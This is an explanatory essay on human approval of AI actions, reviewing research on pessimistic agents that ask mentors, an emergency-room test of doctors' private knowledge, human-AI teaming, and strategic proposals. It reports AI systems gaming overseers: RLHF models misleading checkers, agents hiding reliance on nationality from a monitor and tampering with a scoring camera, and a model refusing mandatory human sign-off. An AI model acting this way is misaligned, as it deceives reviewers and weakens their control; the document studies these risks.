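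The mentor may also have to choose when the choice is hardest. On the grid, rolling cuts might fail and lead to the first nationwide blackout, while cutting off a region would cause the first permanent loss of one. If the AI's set includes a pessimistic model for each of these events that assigns zero value to what follows, every plan has a worst-case value of zero and the engineer must choose. Her handbook may not cover this situation, and her twenty years of running the grid safely are weaker evidence of what she will do tonight.

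Caution is also a drawback when the AI is right. Suppose the cut-off really is the best plan and only the AI can foresee this. A sufficiently pessimistic AI won't do it, because it has never happened before, and the mentor won't think of it. The theorem applies to unprecedented successes as well as unprecedented disasters. Cohen and Hutter mention 2003 experiments by Gaskett in which an extreme form of worst-case planning did more harm than good.

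They still expect their AI to outperform people at many tasks. A 99 percent pessimistic AI should act on patterns that are at least 99 percent likely to be real, and they tentatively think humans very often miss such patterns. That seems plausible for routine work, where the AI has plenty of evidence. The argument is much weaker for a flagged action, since nobody has tried it before and the worked bound needed β = 0.99999.

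### How often the AI has to ask

Cohen and Hutter prove that the chance of asking goes to zero, but they don't show how fast. Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, study how little help an AI needs to avoid catastrophe. In each round, the AI faces a new situation and either acts or asks a mentor, who shows it what she would do. The payoff of a round is the chance of getting through it without a catastrophe, given that none has happened earlier. The overall chance of avoiding catastrophe is therefore the product of the payoffs. An AI that is 99.9 percent safe in each round has a 37 percent chance of getting through a thousand rounds without a catastrophe.

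The AI never observes these payoffs, because in real life people see whether a disaster happened but not how likely it was. It can learn only from the mentor. Its regret is the mentor's overall chance of avoiding catastrophe minus its own. Plaut and colleagues want both this regret and the share of rounds in which the AI asks the mentor to approach zero as the number of rounds grows.

In general, this is impossible. For any AI that asks for help in a share of rounds that shrinks toward zero, there are environments in which the mentor is perfectly safe and the AI is almost certain to cause a catastrophe. To prove this, Plaut and colleagues divide the possible situations into many regions, where knowing the right action in one region doesn't help the AI predict it in the next. Each wrong guess reduces the AI's chance of survival only slightly, but the reductions add up. With 10,000 regions,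 a million rounds, 1,000 questions, and the constant that controls how harmful errors can be set to 1, at least nine regions in ten remain unknown. The AI guesses wrong in about half of them, losing on average 1/40,000 of its chance of survival each time. Its chance of lasting the million rounds is then roughly 1 in 77,000.

The AI fails there even though it can transfer knowledge between similar situations. Plaut and colleagues assume throughout that when two situations are very similar, the action the mentor would take in one is almost as safe in the other as her own choice there. They call this local generalization. The AI also needs the mentor's policy to be simple enough to learn, which means the policy must belong to a class the AI knows in advance, with either finite Littlestone dimension or finite VC dimension. Both are standard measures of how many arbitrary patterns of choices a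 class can reproduce. If only the VC dimension is finite, the situations must also be spread out enough that an adversary can't keep picking the hardest ones.

Under these conditions, Plaut and colleagues give an algorithm whose regret and rate of asking both go to zero. It scores each candidate policy by how well it has predicted the mentor's actions, and mostly follows the policies that score well. But before taking an action, it asks for help if the current situation is too far from every earlier one in which it saw the mentor take that action. It also asks at random now and then to keep the scores up to date.

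The mentor doesn't have to be perfect, but the AI learns to be only about as safe as she is. If she is 99.9 percent safe per round, she has a 37 percent chance of surviving a thousand rounds, and so does an AI with zero regret. Plaut and colleagues therefore want a mentor who is almost always safe over the whole period, and suggest that it may be better to avoid applications that have no such mentor. That standard is demanding for flagged actions such as permanently disconnecting regions from a power grid, because nobody has a record of those decisions that we could check the way we can check a surgeon's record over thousands of operations.

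*Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) extends the result to an AI that must earn a high reward as well as avoid catastrophe. In the paper's example, an AI chooses between two untried actions. One leads to Heaven, where rewards are high forever, and the other to Hell, where they are low forever. The AI can't tell which is which without help. Under some earlier definitions of success, an AI that had gone to Hell would still count as successful, because it does as well as anybody could from there. The paper places Cohen and Hutter's performance result in this group, since it compares the AI with a mentor who takes over from wherever the AI has ended up. The 2025 paper instead compares the AI with a mentor who started from the same place as the AI and made all her own choices.

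The number of questions in this version grows roughly as T^((2n+1)/(2n+2)), where T is the number of rounds and n is the number of dimensions needed to describe a situation. Ignoring constants, over a million rounds the AI would ask in about 3 percent of rounds if n is 1, 53 percent if n is 10 and 93 percent if n is 100. Even with n at 10, an engineer would have to answer about half a million questions, so the AI would provide little relief. Plaut and colleagues say that the algorithm is not ready for practical use. It also needs a perfect measure of how similar two situations are, and it assumes that the AI can observe everything relevant, which excludes cases where the engineer has just learned something by phone that the AI doesn't know.

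### Later attempts by Cohen and Hutter

Nobody can run the 2020 agent on a realistic problem, because updating and comparing its world-models is feasible only if the collection is very simple. Cohen and Hutter offer the design as a guide for building practical approximations.

One approximation is to train a model to imitate trusted people and then penalise the AI for departing from what the imitator would do. Developers of language models already use a penalty of this kind. *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) shows why it may fail for an advanced AI. In a new situation, a good imitator must be uncertain about what the human would do, so it gives some probability to actions she would never take. Suppose it gives a 1 in 1,000 chance that, after some unprecedented event, she would start following a simple plan that maximises the AI's reward. The AI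 can wait for the event and then follow that plan forever, for a total penalty of only about 10 bits, the base-2 logarithm of 1,000. More training data hardly helps, because simple events that have never happened before keep occurring. Cohen and colleagues also fine-tuned a language model under such a penalty and found that it exploited its imitator's uncertainty, with results they describe as bad but not catastrophic.

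Cohen and colleagues propose an imitator that asks the human for help when it is unsure, so that the AI avoids anything she might not do. *Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (2021) had already given error bounds for an imitator that can't start over after a mistake, with the aim of keeping unlikely events unlikely. But the imitator that asks for help takes too much computation to run, so Cohen and colleagues couldn't test their proposal.

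*Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents* (Ebtekar and Cohen, 2026) describes a simpler way to make an AI pessimistic. The AI's real rewards lie between 0 and 1, but it believes that a reward as low as −L is possible. Once it regularly earns good rewards, it sees little to gain from a new scheme and a lot to lose. If L is 100 and its usual work earns 0.9, it will reject a scheme that promises 1 unless it puts the chance of getting −100 forever below about 1 in 1,000. When even its best plan has an expected value of −1 or less, a mentor takes over until the AI's estimate recovers. Mentors also take over at random, with a probability that falls to 10 percent by step 1,000 and 1 percent by step 1,000,000.

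Ebtekar and Cohen prove how quickly this AI catches up with the best of several mentors, which the 2020 paper could not do even for one. They also explain that mentoring differs from approval because a mentor has to know one safe action but doesn't have to recognise every catastrophic one. The agent is still an idealisation that no computer can run exactly. Although it learns from its best mentor, it avoids only what all its mentors avoid, so adding a skilled but reckless mentor could make it more capable and less safe.

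## Emergency-room triage: testing whether the human knows something the algorithm does not

The psychologist Paul Meehl gave an example of when to ignore a formula in *Clinical versus Statistical Prediction* (1954), a book comparing expert judgement with simple formulas. A formula predicts that a man will go to the cinema tonight, but an observer knows that he has just broken his leg, so she should predict that he will stay at home. The formula may predict cinema visits much better than she does in general, but it leaves out broken legs because they are too rare.

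In the off-switch papers' terms, the observer's knowledge is not redundant. But most people who overrule a formula don't know of anything like a broken leg that the formula missed. *Notes on Meehl 1954 Clinical versus Statistical Prediction* quotes a later preface in which Meehl cited a review of 136 studies, at most 5 percent of which found the human judge more accurate. An approver who predicts less well than the AI might still know a relevant fact that the AI doesn't, or she might just be a worse judge. We can find out which if we have enough of her past decisions to examine.

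### The swap test

In *Auditing for Human Expertise*, Alur, Laine and colleagues (2023) tested whether emergency-room doctors know something an algorithm does not. When a patient arrives with acute bleeding in the stomach or gut, a doctor decides whether to admit them or send them home. A standard formula, the Glasgow-Blatchford score, rates the patient's risk from 0 to 23 using nine facts: two blood tests, blood pressure, pulse, sex, and whether the patient has heart failure, liver disease, black stools or a history of fainting with this illness. Guidelines say that patients who score 0 or 1 can safely go home.

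The data covered 3,617 patients at three hospitals between 2014 and 2018. Alur and colleagues counted an outcome as bad if the patient needed an urgent procedure to stop the bleeding, died within 30 days, or went home and was readmitted within 30 days. About 42 percent had a bad outcome. By this measure, only those patients needed to be admitted.

| Who or what decides | Share of bad outcomes admitted | Share of other patients admitted | Correct decisions |
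|---|---|---|---|
| Doctors | 99% | 76% | 55% |
| Admit if score is above 0 | 99% | 81% | 53% |
| Admit if score is above 1 | 98% | 67% | 60% |
| Admit if score is above 2 | 97% | 57% | 66% |
| Admit if score is above 7 | 73% | 16% | 79% |

If sending the patient home is the proposal and the doctor is the approver, the first two percentage columns are the catch rate and the false refusal rate. The doctors caught nearly all the bad proposals, but only by refusing most of the sound ones too.

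By plain accuracy, most of the simple cut-offs beat the doctors. But plain accuracy treats a missed bleed as no worse than an unnecessary night in hospital. Compared with admitting everybody who scores above 1, the doctors caught about 4 more bad outcomes per 1,000 patients and admitted about 52 more people unnecessarily. Their decisions were better if a missed bleed is more than about twelve times as bad as an unnecessary admission. (The percentages are rounded, so the true ratio could be quite different.)

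None of this shows whether the doctors knew anything that the score leaves out. To test this, Alur and colleagues paired patients whose nine facts matched. Suppose doctors admitted one patient in a pair and sent the other home, and only one of the two later had a bad outcome. If the doctors were using just the nine facts, plus some random variation, they were equally likely to admit either patient. Swapping the two decisions should then add errors about as often as it removes them. If the doctors noticed something else that mattered, they will have admitted the patient who had the bad outcome more often than not, and most swaps will add errors.

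The hypothesis is that the decision Ŷ is independent of the outcome Y given the recorded facts X. The test swaps the decisions in each pair with probability one half, counts the errors in the shuffled record, and repeats this 1,000 times. The p-value is roughly the share of shuffled records with fewer errors than the real one.

Among 1,000 pairs of patients with identical facts, 42 swaps would have added errors and 2 would have removed them. A fair coin would produce a split this lopsided less than once in ten billion tries. With all 1,808 possible pairs, 66 swaps would have added errors and 4 would have removed them, although 265 of those pairs did not match exactly. Matching patients on their total score instead gave counts of 71 and 5.

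The result doesn't depend on how anyone weighs missed bad outcomes against unnecessary admissions, because a swap that changes the number of errors always adds one of each or removes one of each. So the doctors could tell apart patients who looked the same on paper, and weren't just being more cautious than the formula.

For example, the doctors may have known whether the patient took blood thinners, which make severe bleeding more likely. The score doesn't include this, and the patient's health record may omit it too, especially if the patient rarely sees a doctor. An emergency-room doctor can find out by asking the patient.

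The test gives strong evidence that the doctors had some extra information but doesn't show that they had much. In 1,738 of the 1,808 pairs, a swap would have changed nothing. The data may also overstate the doctors' accuracy, because a discharge counted as correct if the patient bled again but went to a hospital outside the system. Alur and colleagues also assume that the decision doesn't affect the outcome. They think this is reasonable here because a specialist, usually not the emergency doctor, later decides whether an admitted patient needs urgent treatment.

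The doctors' advantage was also only over an algorithm that used nine facts about each patient. An AI that could read the whole health record and talk to the patient might have all the information the doctors had.

The test is harder to apply to flagged actions because it needs many similar decisions with known outcomes. The result was still inconclusive with 100 pairs of patients, and decisions like permanently cutting a region off from a power grid are too rare to provide even that many cases. A grid operator could test an engineer's routine switching decisions instead, but would have to assume that what the engineer knows about those also helps with the cut-off.

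### How a worse judge can still help

Suppose a formula predicts that each of 100 men will go to the cinema, and 90 of them do. Six of the ten who stay at home have broken legs. An observer sees the broken legs and correctly predicts that those six will stay at home. But she wrongly predicts that 30 of the cinema-goers will stay at home too, and that the other four men who stay at home will go. She is right about 66 men, compared with the formula's 90.

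If her "no" overrides the formula, the combination is right about only 66. If somebody instead asks her whether each man has a broken leg and otherwise follows the formula, the combination is right about 96. She has the same knowledge in both cases, but the veto also lets her poor guesses override the formula.

Her "no" still carries some information. Of the 36 men she expects to stay at home, 6 do (17 percent), compared with 4 of the other 64 (6 percent). Whether that difference matters depends on the decision, as it did for the orchardist and the road authority, who had different thresholds for frost. It would matter to someone who should act once the chance of a man staying at home passes 10 percent, but someone who only wants to be right as often as possible should ignore her, because five in six of the men she expects to stay at home still go to the cinema.

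Alur and colleagues give a similar example in which the outcome is Y = X + U + noise. The algorithm is given only X, and its average squared error is 1.33. The expert sees both X and U but responds only to whether each is positive or negative, and adds some noise. Her error is 2.67, or 1.92 after the best linear correction of her forecasts. The swap test can still detect that she is using U. An algorithm that also used her forecast could reduce its error to about 1.2, and one given U itself could reduce it to 1.

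In *Integrating Expert Judgment and Algorithmic Decision Making*, Alur, Laine and colleagues (2024) sorted the same patients into seven groups within which simple decision trees could barely distinguish the patients who would do badly from the rest. The real doctors' decisions were still related to the outcomes within these groups, which suggests the doctors knew something the trees did not. But on 724 patients held back for testing, adding the doctors' decisions to the predictions reduced the average squared error only from 0.1442 to 0.1362, a difference that could easily be chance.

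The doctors' judgement may still be valuable for some patients. Under one policy, the doctors decide for only one of the seven groups and a fixed rule covers the rest, which automates 86 percent of decisions. This would reduce the share of patients without a bad outcome who are admitted unnecessarily from 77 percent to 53.6 percent. But it would also reduce the share of bad outcomes caught from 99.7 percent to 97.4 percent, below the 99 percent minimum in guidelines, so Alur and colleagues warn that the policy may not be suitable for real emergency rooms.

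*Explanations are a Means to an End* (2025) describes a more general test for private information. An analyst adds people's past decisions to the model's inputs and checks whether the best achievable result improves. If it does, the people knew something that wasn't in the original inputs.

### Whether people and AI do better together

An approver who knows something useful also has to use it well, and experiments suggest that people often don't. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment measured how well people did alone, the AI did alone, and the two did together. The paper reports each difference as Hedges' g, the gap between two averages divided by the standard deviation, with a correction for small samples.

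| Comparison | Average effect (g) |
|---|---|
| Together, against people alone | +0.64 |
| Together, against the better of the two alone | −0.23 |
| The same, where people were better alone | +0.46 |
| The same, where the AI was better alone | −0.54 |

People did better with AI help, but on average a person and an AI together did worse than the better of the two alone. The split in the last two rows matters most for sign-off. When the AI was the better judge, adding a human usually made the outcome worse than leaving the AI to decide.

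In one set of experiments in the review, an AI that was 73 percent accurate at spotting fake hotel reviews worked with people who were 55 percent accurate, and together they reached 69 percent. When the task was identifying birds, the AI was again 73 percent accurate, but people were 81 percent accurate and together they reached 90 percent. Vaccaro and colleagues suspect that people who are better at a task are also better at judging when to trust the AI.

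In more than 95 percent of the systems studied, the human made the final decision after receiving the AI's input. That is close to sign-off, although participants could usually choose their own answer and not just block the AI's. Results varied widely between experiments, and participants included crowdworkers and students as well as doctors. The experiments measured only how well people did the task, so they wouldn't account for a patient's right to refuse a transfusion, for instance.

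Later evidence mostly supports the average loss. *Confirmation bias* (2025) points out that the 2024 review found no overall effect among studies from 2022 and 2023, so the loss might have been fading. But Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, found a loss again in an almost entirely new set of experiments, all with generative AI. Across 1,955 results from 420 papers, people with AI beat people alone by 0.53. Only 171 of those results came from experiments that also tested the AI alone, and in these, people with AI did worse than the better of people alone and the AI alone by 0.35. Without the outlying experiments, the loss was 0.20.

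AI agents found and read the papers for the 2026 analysis and extracted the numbers. Humans checked only 30 papers at each stage, so the figures need some caution. The analysis confirms the average loss, but the evidence that the loss depends on whether the human or the AI was better alone still comes from the 2024 review. The 2026 analysis also found better joint results when people and AI divided the work. That finding is exploratory, but it fits the cinema example, where the observer helped most by reporting on legs and leaving the rest to the formula.

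Extra information can't hurt someone who uses it perfectly. This is true in the off-switch game, and *Algorithmic Feature Highlighting for Human-AI Decision-Making* (2026) makes the same point. The loss must therefore come from how people use the information. People may give the AI's advice too much or too little weight, so *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) separates what the AI's and the human's information could achieve together from what people achieve with it.

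*Explaining and Improving Information Complementarities in Multi-Agent Decision-making* (2025) analyses an experiment on spotting faked videos. The AI's predictions carried about 65 percent of the greatest possible value of information for the task, compared with about 15 percent for people's unaided decisions. The AI and the people relied on partly different clues, so combining them could have helped. But when people saw the AI's predictions before deciding, their decisions carried only about 30 percent.

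### What the approver may still know, and whether the AI could ask

An approver may know at least four things that an AI with better foresight doesn't: her own preferences, local facts missing from its data, whether the situation is a drill or a mistake, and how often the system has failed before. The AI could try asking her about each. She would then supply the fact and the AI would work out what follows from it, which it does better than she does. If she is only asked to approve the plan, she has to work out for herself whether a fact she knows makes it a bad one.

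Her preferences are the easiest to ask about, because the AI can do it when nothing is urgent. The grid AI could ask the engineer how she weighs a permanent loss of power for a few people against a temporary one for many. Her answer would be more useful than a refusal, which doesn't show whether she objected to the number of people or to the permanence. She may not know what she prefers until she sees a real case, so the AI may have to ask again once it has a definite plan. But if the AI's model leaves out a factor such as permanence, the AI won't ask about it.

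Local facts can be just as easy to obtain. An AI could ask the patient directly, "Do you take blood thinners?" It is harder to know what to ask, since nobody predicting cinema visits would think to ask every man about his legs. A request for approval can bring out facts that no prepared list of questions would have covered. When the engineer sees that the plan cuts power to the north, she may remember that the hospital's backup generator is in pieces. But the AI could get the same benefit without asking for her approval, by showing her the plan and asking what she knows that might make it go wrong. It could then change the plan to keep the hospital supplied.

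An approver may know something she can't put into words. A doctor may feel that a patient looks worse than she would expect from the numbers, but be unable to say why. The AI could still ask how worried she is and learn from past patients how much her worry predicts. Alur and colleagues do much the same using doctors' decisions to admit patients, and show that the method extends to free-form notes. A flagged action has no past cases to learn from, so the designer has to decide in advance how much a hunch should count. Giving the approver a veto makes her hunch decisive, while asking for her opinion lets the AI weigh it against everything else and perhaps dismiss it.

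The engineer may also know that technicians are testing the sensors this afternoon and that the overload on the screen isn't real. The AI can ask whether anyone is running a test, but it has to ask somebody who would know and use a channel that the test isn't feeding with false data. A person may also suspect a false alarm without being told of a test, because the alarm doesn't fit with what else she knows, as the Soviet officer Stanislav Petrov did in 1983. The AI could ask about that suspicion too, but the answer would help only if the AI were willing to believe her over its own sensors.

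Asking the engineer what she knows is least reliable when she knows about the AI's record of failure, because the AI may be at fault. Suppose she remembers that the AI reported 99.9 percent confidence on 200 occasions and was wrong on 10 of them. The real error rate is 5 percent, fifty times the 0.1 percent implied by that confidence. A well-designed AI could ask for this record and lower its confidence. But a faulty one might dismiss the record, like the AI with the mistyped sign in Carey's example, and then only her refusal can stop the plan. If all ten failures happened during ice storms, she can refuse permanent cut-offs during ice storms without knowing why the forecasts go wrong.

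## Proposals designed to be approved

The earlier formula for the value of a veto treats p, the share of flagged proposals that are catastrophic, as a fixed number. That assumption is reasonable in an emergency room, where patients don't choose their symptoms. But an AI that needs approval can choose which plan to submit and how to describe it, so the approval step changes the proposals as well as filtering them.

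### Offering as much as the approver will accept

Thomas Romer and Howard Rosenthal modelled this in *Political Resource Allocation, Controlled Agendas, and the Status Quo* (1978). In their model, an agenda setter, such as an agency that wants a large budget, makes one proposal. Voters can accept it or fall back on a fixed default, but they can't amend it.

Suppose the grid AI has to decide how many gigawatts of supply to disconnect permanently. The engineer thinks 1 is right, and the AI wants 3. If she refuses the AI's proposal, it disconnects nothing. Both prefer outcomes closer to their own ideal. Since 0 is 1 gigawatt below the engineer's ideal, she will accept anything up to 2, which is 1 gigawatt above it. The AI therefore proposes 2, and she agrees.

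Without her power to veto, the AI would have disconnected 3. That power changed the outcome by a gigawatt, although she never used it. Anyone who looked only at her record would see that she approved everything and might conclude that the approval step was useless.

Now suppose that refusal lets the cascade spread, which she considers as bad as disconnecting 3 gigawatts. The default is then at −1 on the line, 2 gigawatts from her ideal, and she will accept any proposal to disconnect up to 3 gigawatts.

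| Default | Most she will accept | What the AI proposes | Distance from her ideal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 0.5 |
| 0 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| −0.5 | 2.5 | 2.5 | 1.5 |
| −1 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| −2 | 4 | 3 | 2 |

The worse the default, the less the veto restrains the AI, and when the default is −1 or lower, the veto has no effect. This is a problem in emergencies, when refusing is often dangerous. The AI also benefits if the engineer merely believes that refusing would be terrible, so someone other than the AI should tell her what will happen if she refuses.

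The AI can propose the most an engineer will accept only if it knows what that is. Suppose two engineers share the night shift. One would accept 2 and the other only 1.2, and the AI doesn't know which of them is on duty. If it offers 2, it gets 2 half the time and 0 the other half, so it ends up 2 away from its ideal on average. If it offers 1.2, both engineers accept and it ends up 1.8 away. It therefore offers 1.2, and the more lenient engineer gets nearly what she wanted because the AI couldn't tell her from her colleague. An AI that predicted people well enough to know her limit would offer her 2 instead.

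The model also assumes that she can tell where on the line a proposal lies. If the AI's plan would disconnect 3 gigawatts but she thinks it would disconnect 2, she approves it.

### Choosing which tests to run

An approver who can't judge a plan herself will ask for evidence that it is safe. In *Bayesian Persuasion* (2011), Emir Kamenica and Matthew Gentzkow work out how much the party seeking approval gains from choosing what evidence to collect. Their example is a prosecutor who decides how to investigate a defendant and must tell the judge whatever the investigation finds.

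Suppose 30 percent of the AI's plans are safe, and the engineer approves a plan if she is at least 50 percent confident that it is safe. With no other information, she refuses them all. The AI's goal is to get every plan approved, and it designs the safety test. Its best design passes every safe plan and three in seven of the unsafe ones. Out of 100 plans, 30 safe and 30 unsafe ones pass. A pass therefore makes the engineer exactly 50 percent confident, so she approves all 60.

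In this story, she knows how the test works and draws the right conclusion from each result. A 50 percent threshold makes sense only if approving an unsafe plan loses as much as approving a safe one gains. She gains 30 and loses 30, which leaves her at zero, where she would have been if she had never read a report. A test that passed only the safe plans would have gained her 30.

If she needs 99 percent confidence, the AI can let through only about 0.3 unsafe plans per 100, and she approves about 30.3 in total. But an approver needs that much confidence when an unsafe plan does 99 times as much harm as a safe one does good. The harm from the 0.3 unsafe plans therefore cancels the benefit of the about 30 safe ones, and her net gain is again zero.

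She can do better by requiring more confidence than her own costs and benefits call for. The last column of this table assumes that an unsafe plan costs only as much as a safe one gains:

| Confidence she requires | Approved per 100 plans | Unsafe plans approved | Her net gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 60 | 30 | 0 |
| 75% | 40 | 10 | 20 |
| 90% | 33.3 | 3.3 | 26.7 |
| 99% | 30.3 | 0.3 | 29.7 |

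This works only if the AI expects her to keep to the standard. Once she is presented with a plan that has a 60 percent chance of being safe, she gains by approving it, and an AI that foresees this will design its test accordingly. She therefore needs a rule she can't waive.

Everything so far depends on the AI reporting its test results truthfully. It can choose a lenient test, but it can't hide or change the outcome, and the engineer knows how lenient the test is. Suppose instead that the AI can report a pass whatever the result. A wary engineer then ignores the reports and refuses every plan, while a trusting one approves all 100 and ends up at −40, much worse off than with no reports. The managers who approved the last launch of the space shuttle Challenger in 1986 likewise depended on what other people passed on to them.

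An AI that shared the engineer's aims would choose the test that passes only safe plans, because it gains whatever she gains. Its reports would then be worth 30 to her instead of zero, even though her skill and her veto are unchanged.

Both models lead to much the same conclusion. If the proposer knows what the approver will accept and their preferences differ enough, the approver ends up no better off than if she had refused everything. Her veto protects her from anything worse than the default, but a ban on the action would also do that.

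### Training a model on approval

In both models the proposer works out what the approver will accept. A language model can learn to produce acceptable proposals without working this out if developers train it on human approval. Many developers use reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people rate a model's answers, a second model learns to imitate their ratings, and developers then train the first model to score well with the second.

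Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested how reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) affects people's ability to check a model's answers. Models answered questions about long passages and solved programming problems. Thirty-five experienced readers had three minutes to judge whether each reading answer was right, and ten students who knew Python had ten minutes to judge each program. Both groups earned more for correct judgements.

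After training, the checkers approved more of the models' answers, but hardly more of the answers were correct. The last two columns show how often checkers rejected wrong answers on questions the model got wrong both before and after training.

| Task and source of the reward | Rise in approval (points) | Wrong answers rejected before | Wrong answers rejected after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, general user preferences | 9.4 | 53% | 30% |
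| Reading, ratings of similar answers | 6.0 | 59% | 35% |
| Programming, two simple tests | 14.3 | 70% | 52% |

The checkers' rate of rejecting wrong answers fell by about 18 to 24 percentage points, though they were no less diligent. On the programming task, they spent slightly longer on each program after the models were trained, 558 seconds compared with 540, and wrote slightly more tests of their own. The trained models defended wrong answers with more consistent arguments and more convincing evidence, some of it invented.

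Wen and colleagues trained the models with ordinary methods and didn't tell them to mislead anyone. A detector that had almost perfectly identified faulty programs from a deliberately sabotaged model did little better than chance on programs from these models.

The models were small even for 2024, and checkers with more time might have caught more errors. The programming reward was also a stand-in for human judgement, since it depended on whether each program passed its two simplest tests. But when Wen and colleagues rewarded the models for being correct, the models became more correct, and their wrong answers misled people far less often. The problem therefore came from rewarding what looked right to a checker. For an action that nobody has taken, a developer has no record of correct answers to reward instead.

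### Rewarding only steps that an overseer endorses in advance

*MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) keeps human approval in training but changes what that approval rewards. An ordinary reinforcement learner is optimized for later rewards as well as immediate ones, so it can learn to take an early step whose only use is to earn a high score on a later step, even if the overseer doesn't understand the connection.

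MONA, short for myopic optimization with non-myopic approval, removes the later rewards. The AI learns to maximise

r(now) + r(approval)

where r(now) is the immediate reward for a step and r(approval) is the overseer's own estimate of how useful that step will be in the future. The AI can still learn long plans, but only because the overseer sees the point of each step.

Farquhar and colleagues compared the two methods on three tasks. In one, a language model wrote tests for a program and then the program itself. With ordinary training, it learned to write tests that were correct but too easy, then programs that passed them without solving the problem. It earned a high measured reward despite its poor true performance. The MONA model received the same feedback at each step, earned a lower measured reward and wrote better programs.

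The second task was deciding on loan applications without using the applicant's nationality. In the artificial data, cash flow predicted the right decision 70 percent of the time and nationality predicted it every time. A monitor penalised any mention of nationality. The ordinary model learned not to trigger the monitor but used nationality anyway. Farquhar and colleagues confirmed this by changing the nationality on each application, which made the model's performance collapse. The MONA model did about as well as possible without nationality, and the same change didn't affect its performance. In the third task, a simple grid world, an agent could interfere with the camera that scored it. The ordinary agent learned to do so and the MONA agent didn't.

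The overseer has to judge each step by whether it seems like a good idea, without seeing how it turns out. When Farquhar and colleagues based approval on the simulated results of a step in the loan task, the model went back to using nationality. Although results are normally the best evidence about a plan, a misleading plan may produce excellent results by the overseer's measure, and rewarding those results teaches the AI to mislead.

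A drawback of MONA is that the AI can't learn good strategies that its overseer fails to appreciate. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of Move 37 in the Go program AlphaGo's second game against Lee Sedol, which top players first took for a blunder and later recognised as brilliant. An AI trained with MONA would probably never learn to play it, because an expert would have rated it poorly. Farquhar and colleagues therefore propose MONA for later systems whose tricks people can't detect, and don't recommend it for the systems of early 2025, whose tricks people could still find and correct.

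This is a serious limitation for sign-off. Like Cohen and Hutter's pessimistic AI, an AI trained with MONA won't choose the permanent cut-off if only the AI can see why it is the best plan.

MONA also doesn't help when a single step can do the damage. Farquhar and colleagues prove that the AI still has a reason to make its current step look better to the overseer than it is. They advise developers to keep each step well below the size at which it could do unacceptable harm, but a flagged action is by definition above that size. Developers could use MONA to stop an AI from learning to set up a bad cut-off over several weeks, but the engineer would still have to judge the cut-off itself.

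### How persuasive the AI is

By 2026, AI systems could argue more persuasively than people who argue professionally. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) ran 18,978 text conversations with 6,923 people. In most of them, an AI or a human tried to change the participant's view on a British policy question. Participants rated their agreement from 0 to 100 before and after, and a control group chatted about a neutral topic.

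The AI moved people by about 13 points more than the neutral chat did. Elite debaters, including four world champions, moved them by 8.3 points, even though they had chosen the topics, researched them for eight hours on average and stood to win up to £1,000. Professional canvassers moved them by 6.9 points. Among people who initially opposed the policy, 48 percent of those who talked to the AI ended up supporting it, compared with 24 to 34 percent of those who talked to human persuaders, depending on the group.

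The AI also did better when money was involved. People could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Compared with the control group, canvassers from a firm that had raised funds for the charity for years increased donations by 6.6 pence per person, and the AI increased them by 21.3 pence.

The AI's advantage seems to come from volume. It wrote 294 words per message almost instantly, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about a minute and a half. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited the AI to human message length and speed, it made about 12 checkable claims per conversation instead of 37 and did no better than debaters who had practised against it. False claims persuaded people about as well as true ones. Whether people felt that their partner had lied or made things up was almost unrelated to how many of the partner's claims were false (a correlation of 0.05).

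Five to ten months later, the AI's effect had shrunk from 12.9 points to 1.9. This decline matters for elections, but an approver only has to stay persuaded until she signs off.

These results may overstate the danger to a professional. The participants were survey volunteers discussing politics, and the AI's lead over human persuaders was smaller among people who knew more about the topic. An engineer deciding about her own grid has more knowledge and more at stake than they did. But the AI knows far more than she does about a flagged action, so she may be unable to check most of what it writes. An organisation could limit the length of the AI's case and make it wait between messages. That would remove much of its advantage in volume, but might also remove a fact she needed. The organisation could also have someone else check the AI's claims.

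### When the AI argues against sign-off

An AI can also argue against the approval step itself. In *A Virtuous AI Is an Existential Risk*, Del Pinal, Lee and Ohn (2026) print a conversation with a model they trained to follow a "virtuous agent" constitution, a list of principles based on Aristotle's ethics that places independent judgement above obedience. In the scenario, the model works for a law firm and decides which documents the firm may withhold from the other side under lawyer-client confidentiality. Each week, staff check about 2 percent of its decisions and agree with 99.1 percent of those. Another AI, playing a junior partner, suggests that a human sign off on every decision.

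The model replied that 99.1 percent agreement meant reviewers would change almost nothing, that reviewing a case with 412,000 documents would take weeks or months, and that human reviewers disagree with each other anyway. It concluded that full review "would not meaningfully improve correctness". When asked, it said it would not comply if the firm made sign-off compulsory.

This is partly reasonable, because reviewing that case at a minute per document would take nearly 7,000 hours. But if the weekly checks are representative, reviewers would disagree with the model on about 3,700 of the 412,000 documents. Whether review is worthwhile depends on how often the reviewers would be right about those and how much damage each wrongly released document would do, and the model gave no estimate of either.

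An honest AI with an excellent record could make the same argument and be correct, so the engineer can't tell from the argument alone which kind of AI she is dealing with.

The conversation is a single example in an invented setting, and Del Pinal and colleagues deliberately gave the partner a weak reason for the change, so it doesn't show how often AI systems behave this way. In the wider study, models trained on the virtuous constitution resisted human control more than models trained to be subordinate, but the subordinate models were more willing to carry out harmful requests. Training an AI never to argue with its approver therefore makes it more important that the approver is competent and well-meaning.

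*The Veto Variable* argues that an AI doesn't need unusual values to prefer a weaker veto. Suppose an AI is certain of its goal, and the engineer vetoes 5 percent of its plans. If the AI loses 100 points by its own measure with each veto, it loses an average of 5 points per plan. If she vetoed only 2 percent, it would lose 3 fewer points per plan, whether its goal was to make paperclips or to cure malaria.

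An AI whose goal is human welfare has a strong reason not to harm humanity. It may still have a reason to weaken the approvers' veto, because the approvers are very few compared with everyone whose welfare counts. That reason disappears if the goal also gives enough weight to people's informed control over what happens to them.

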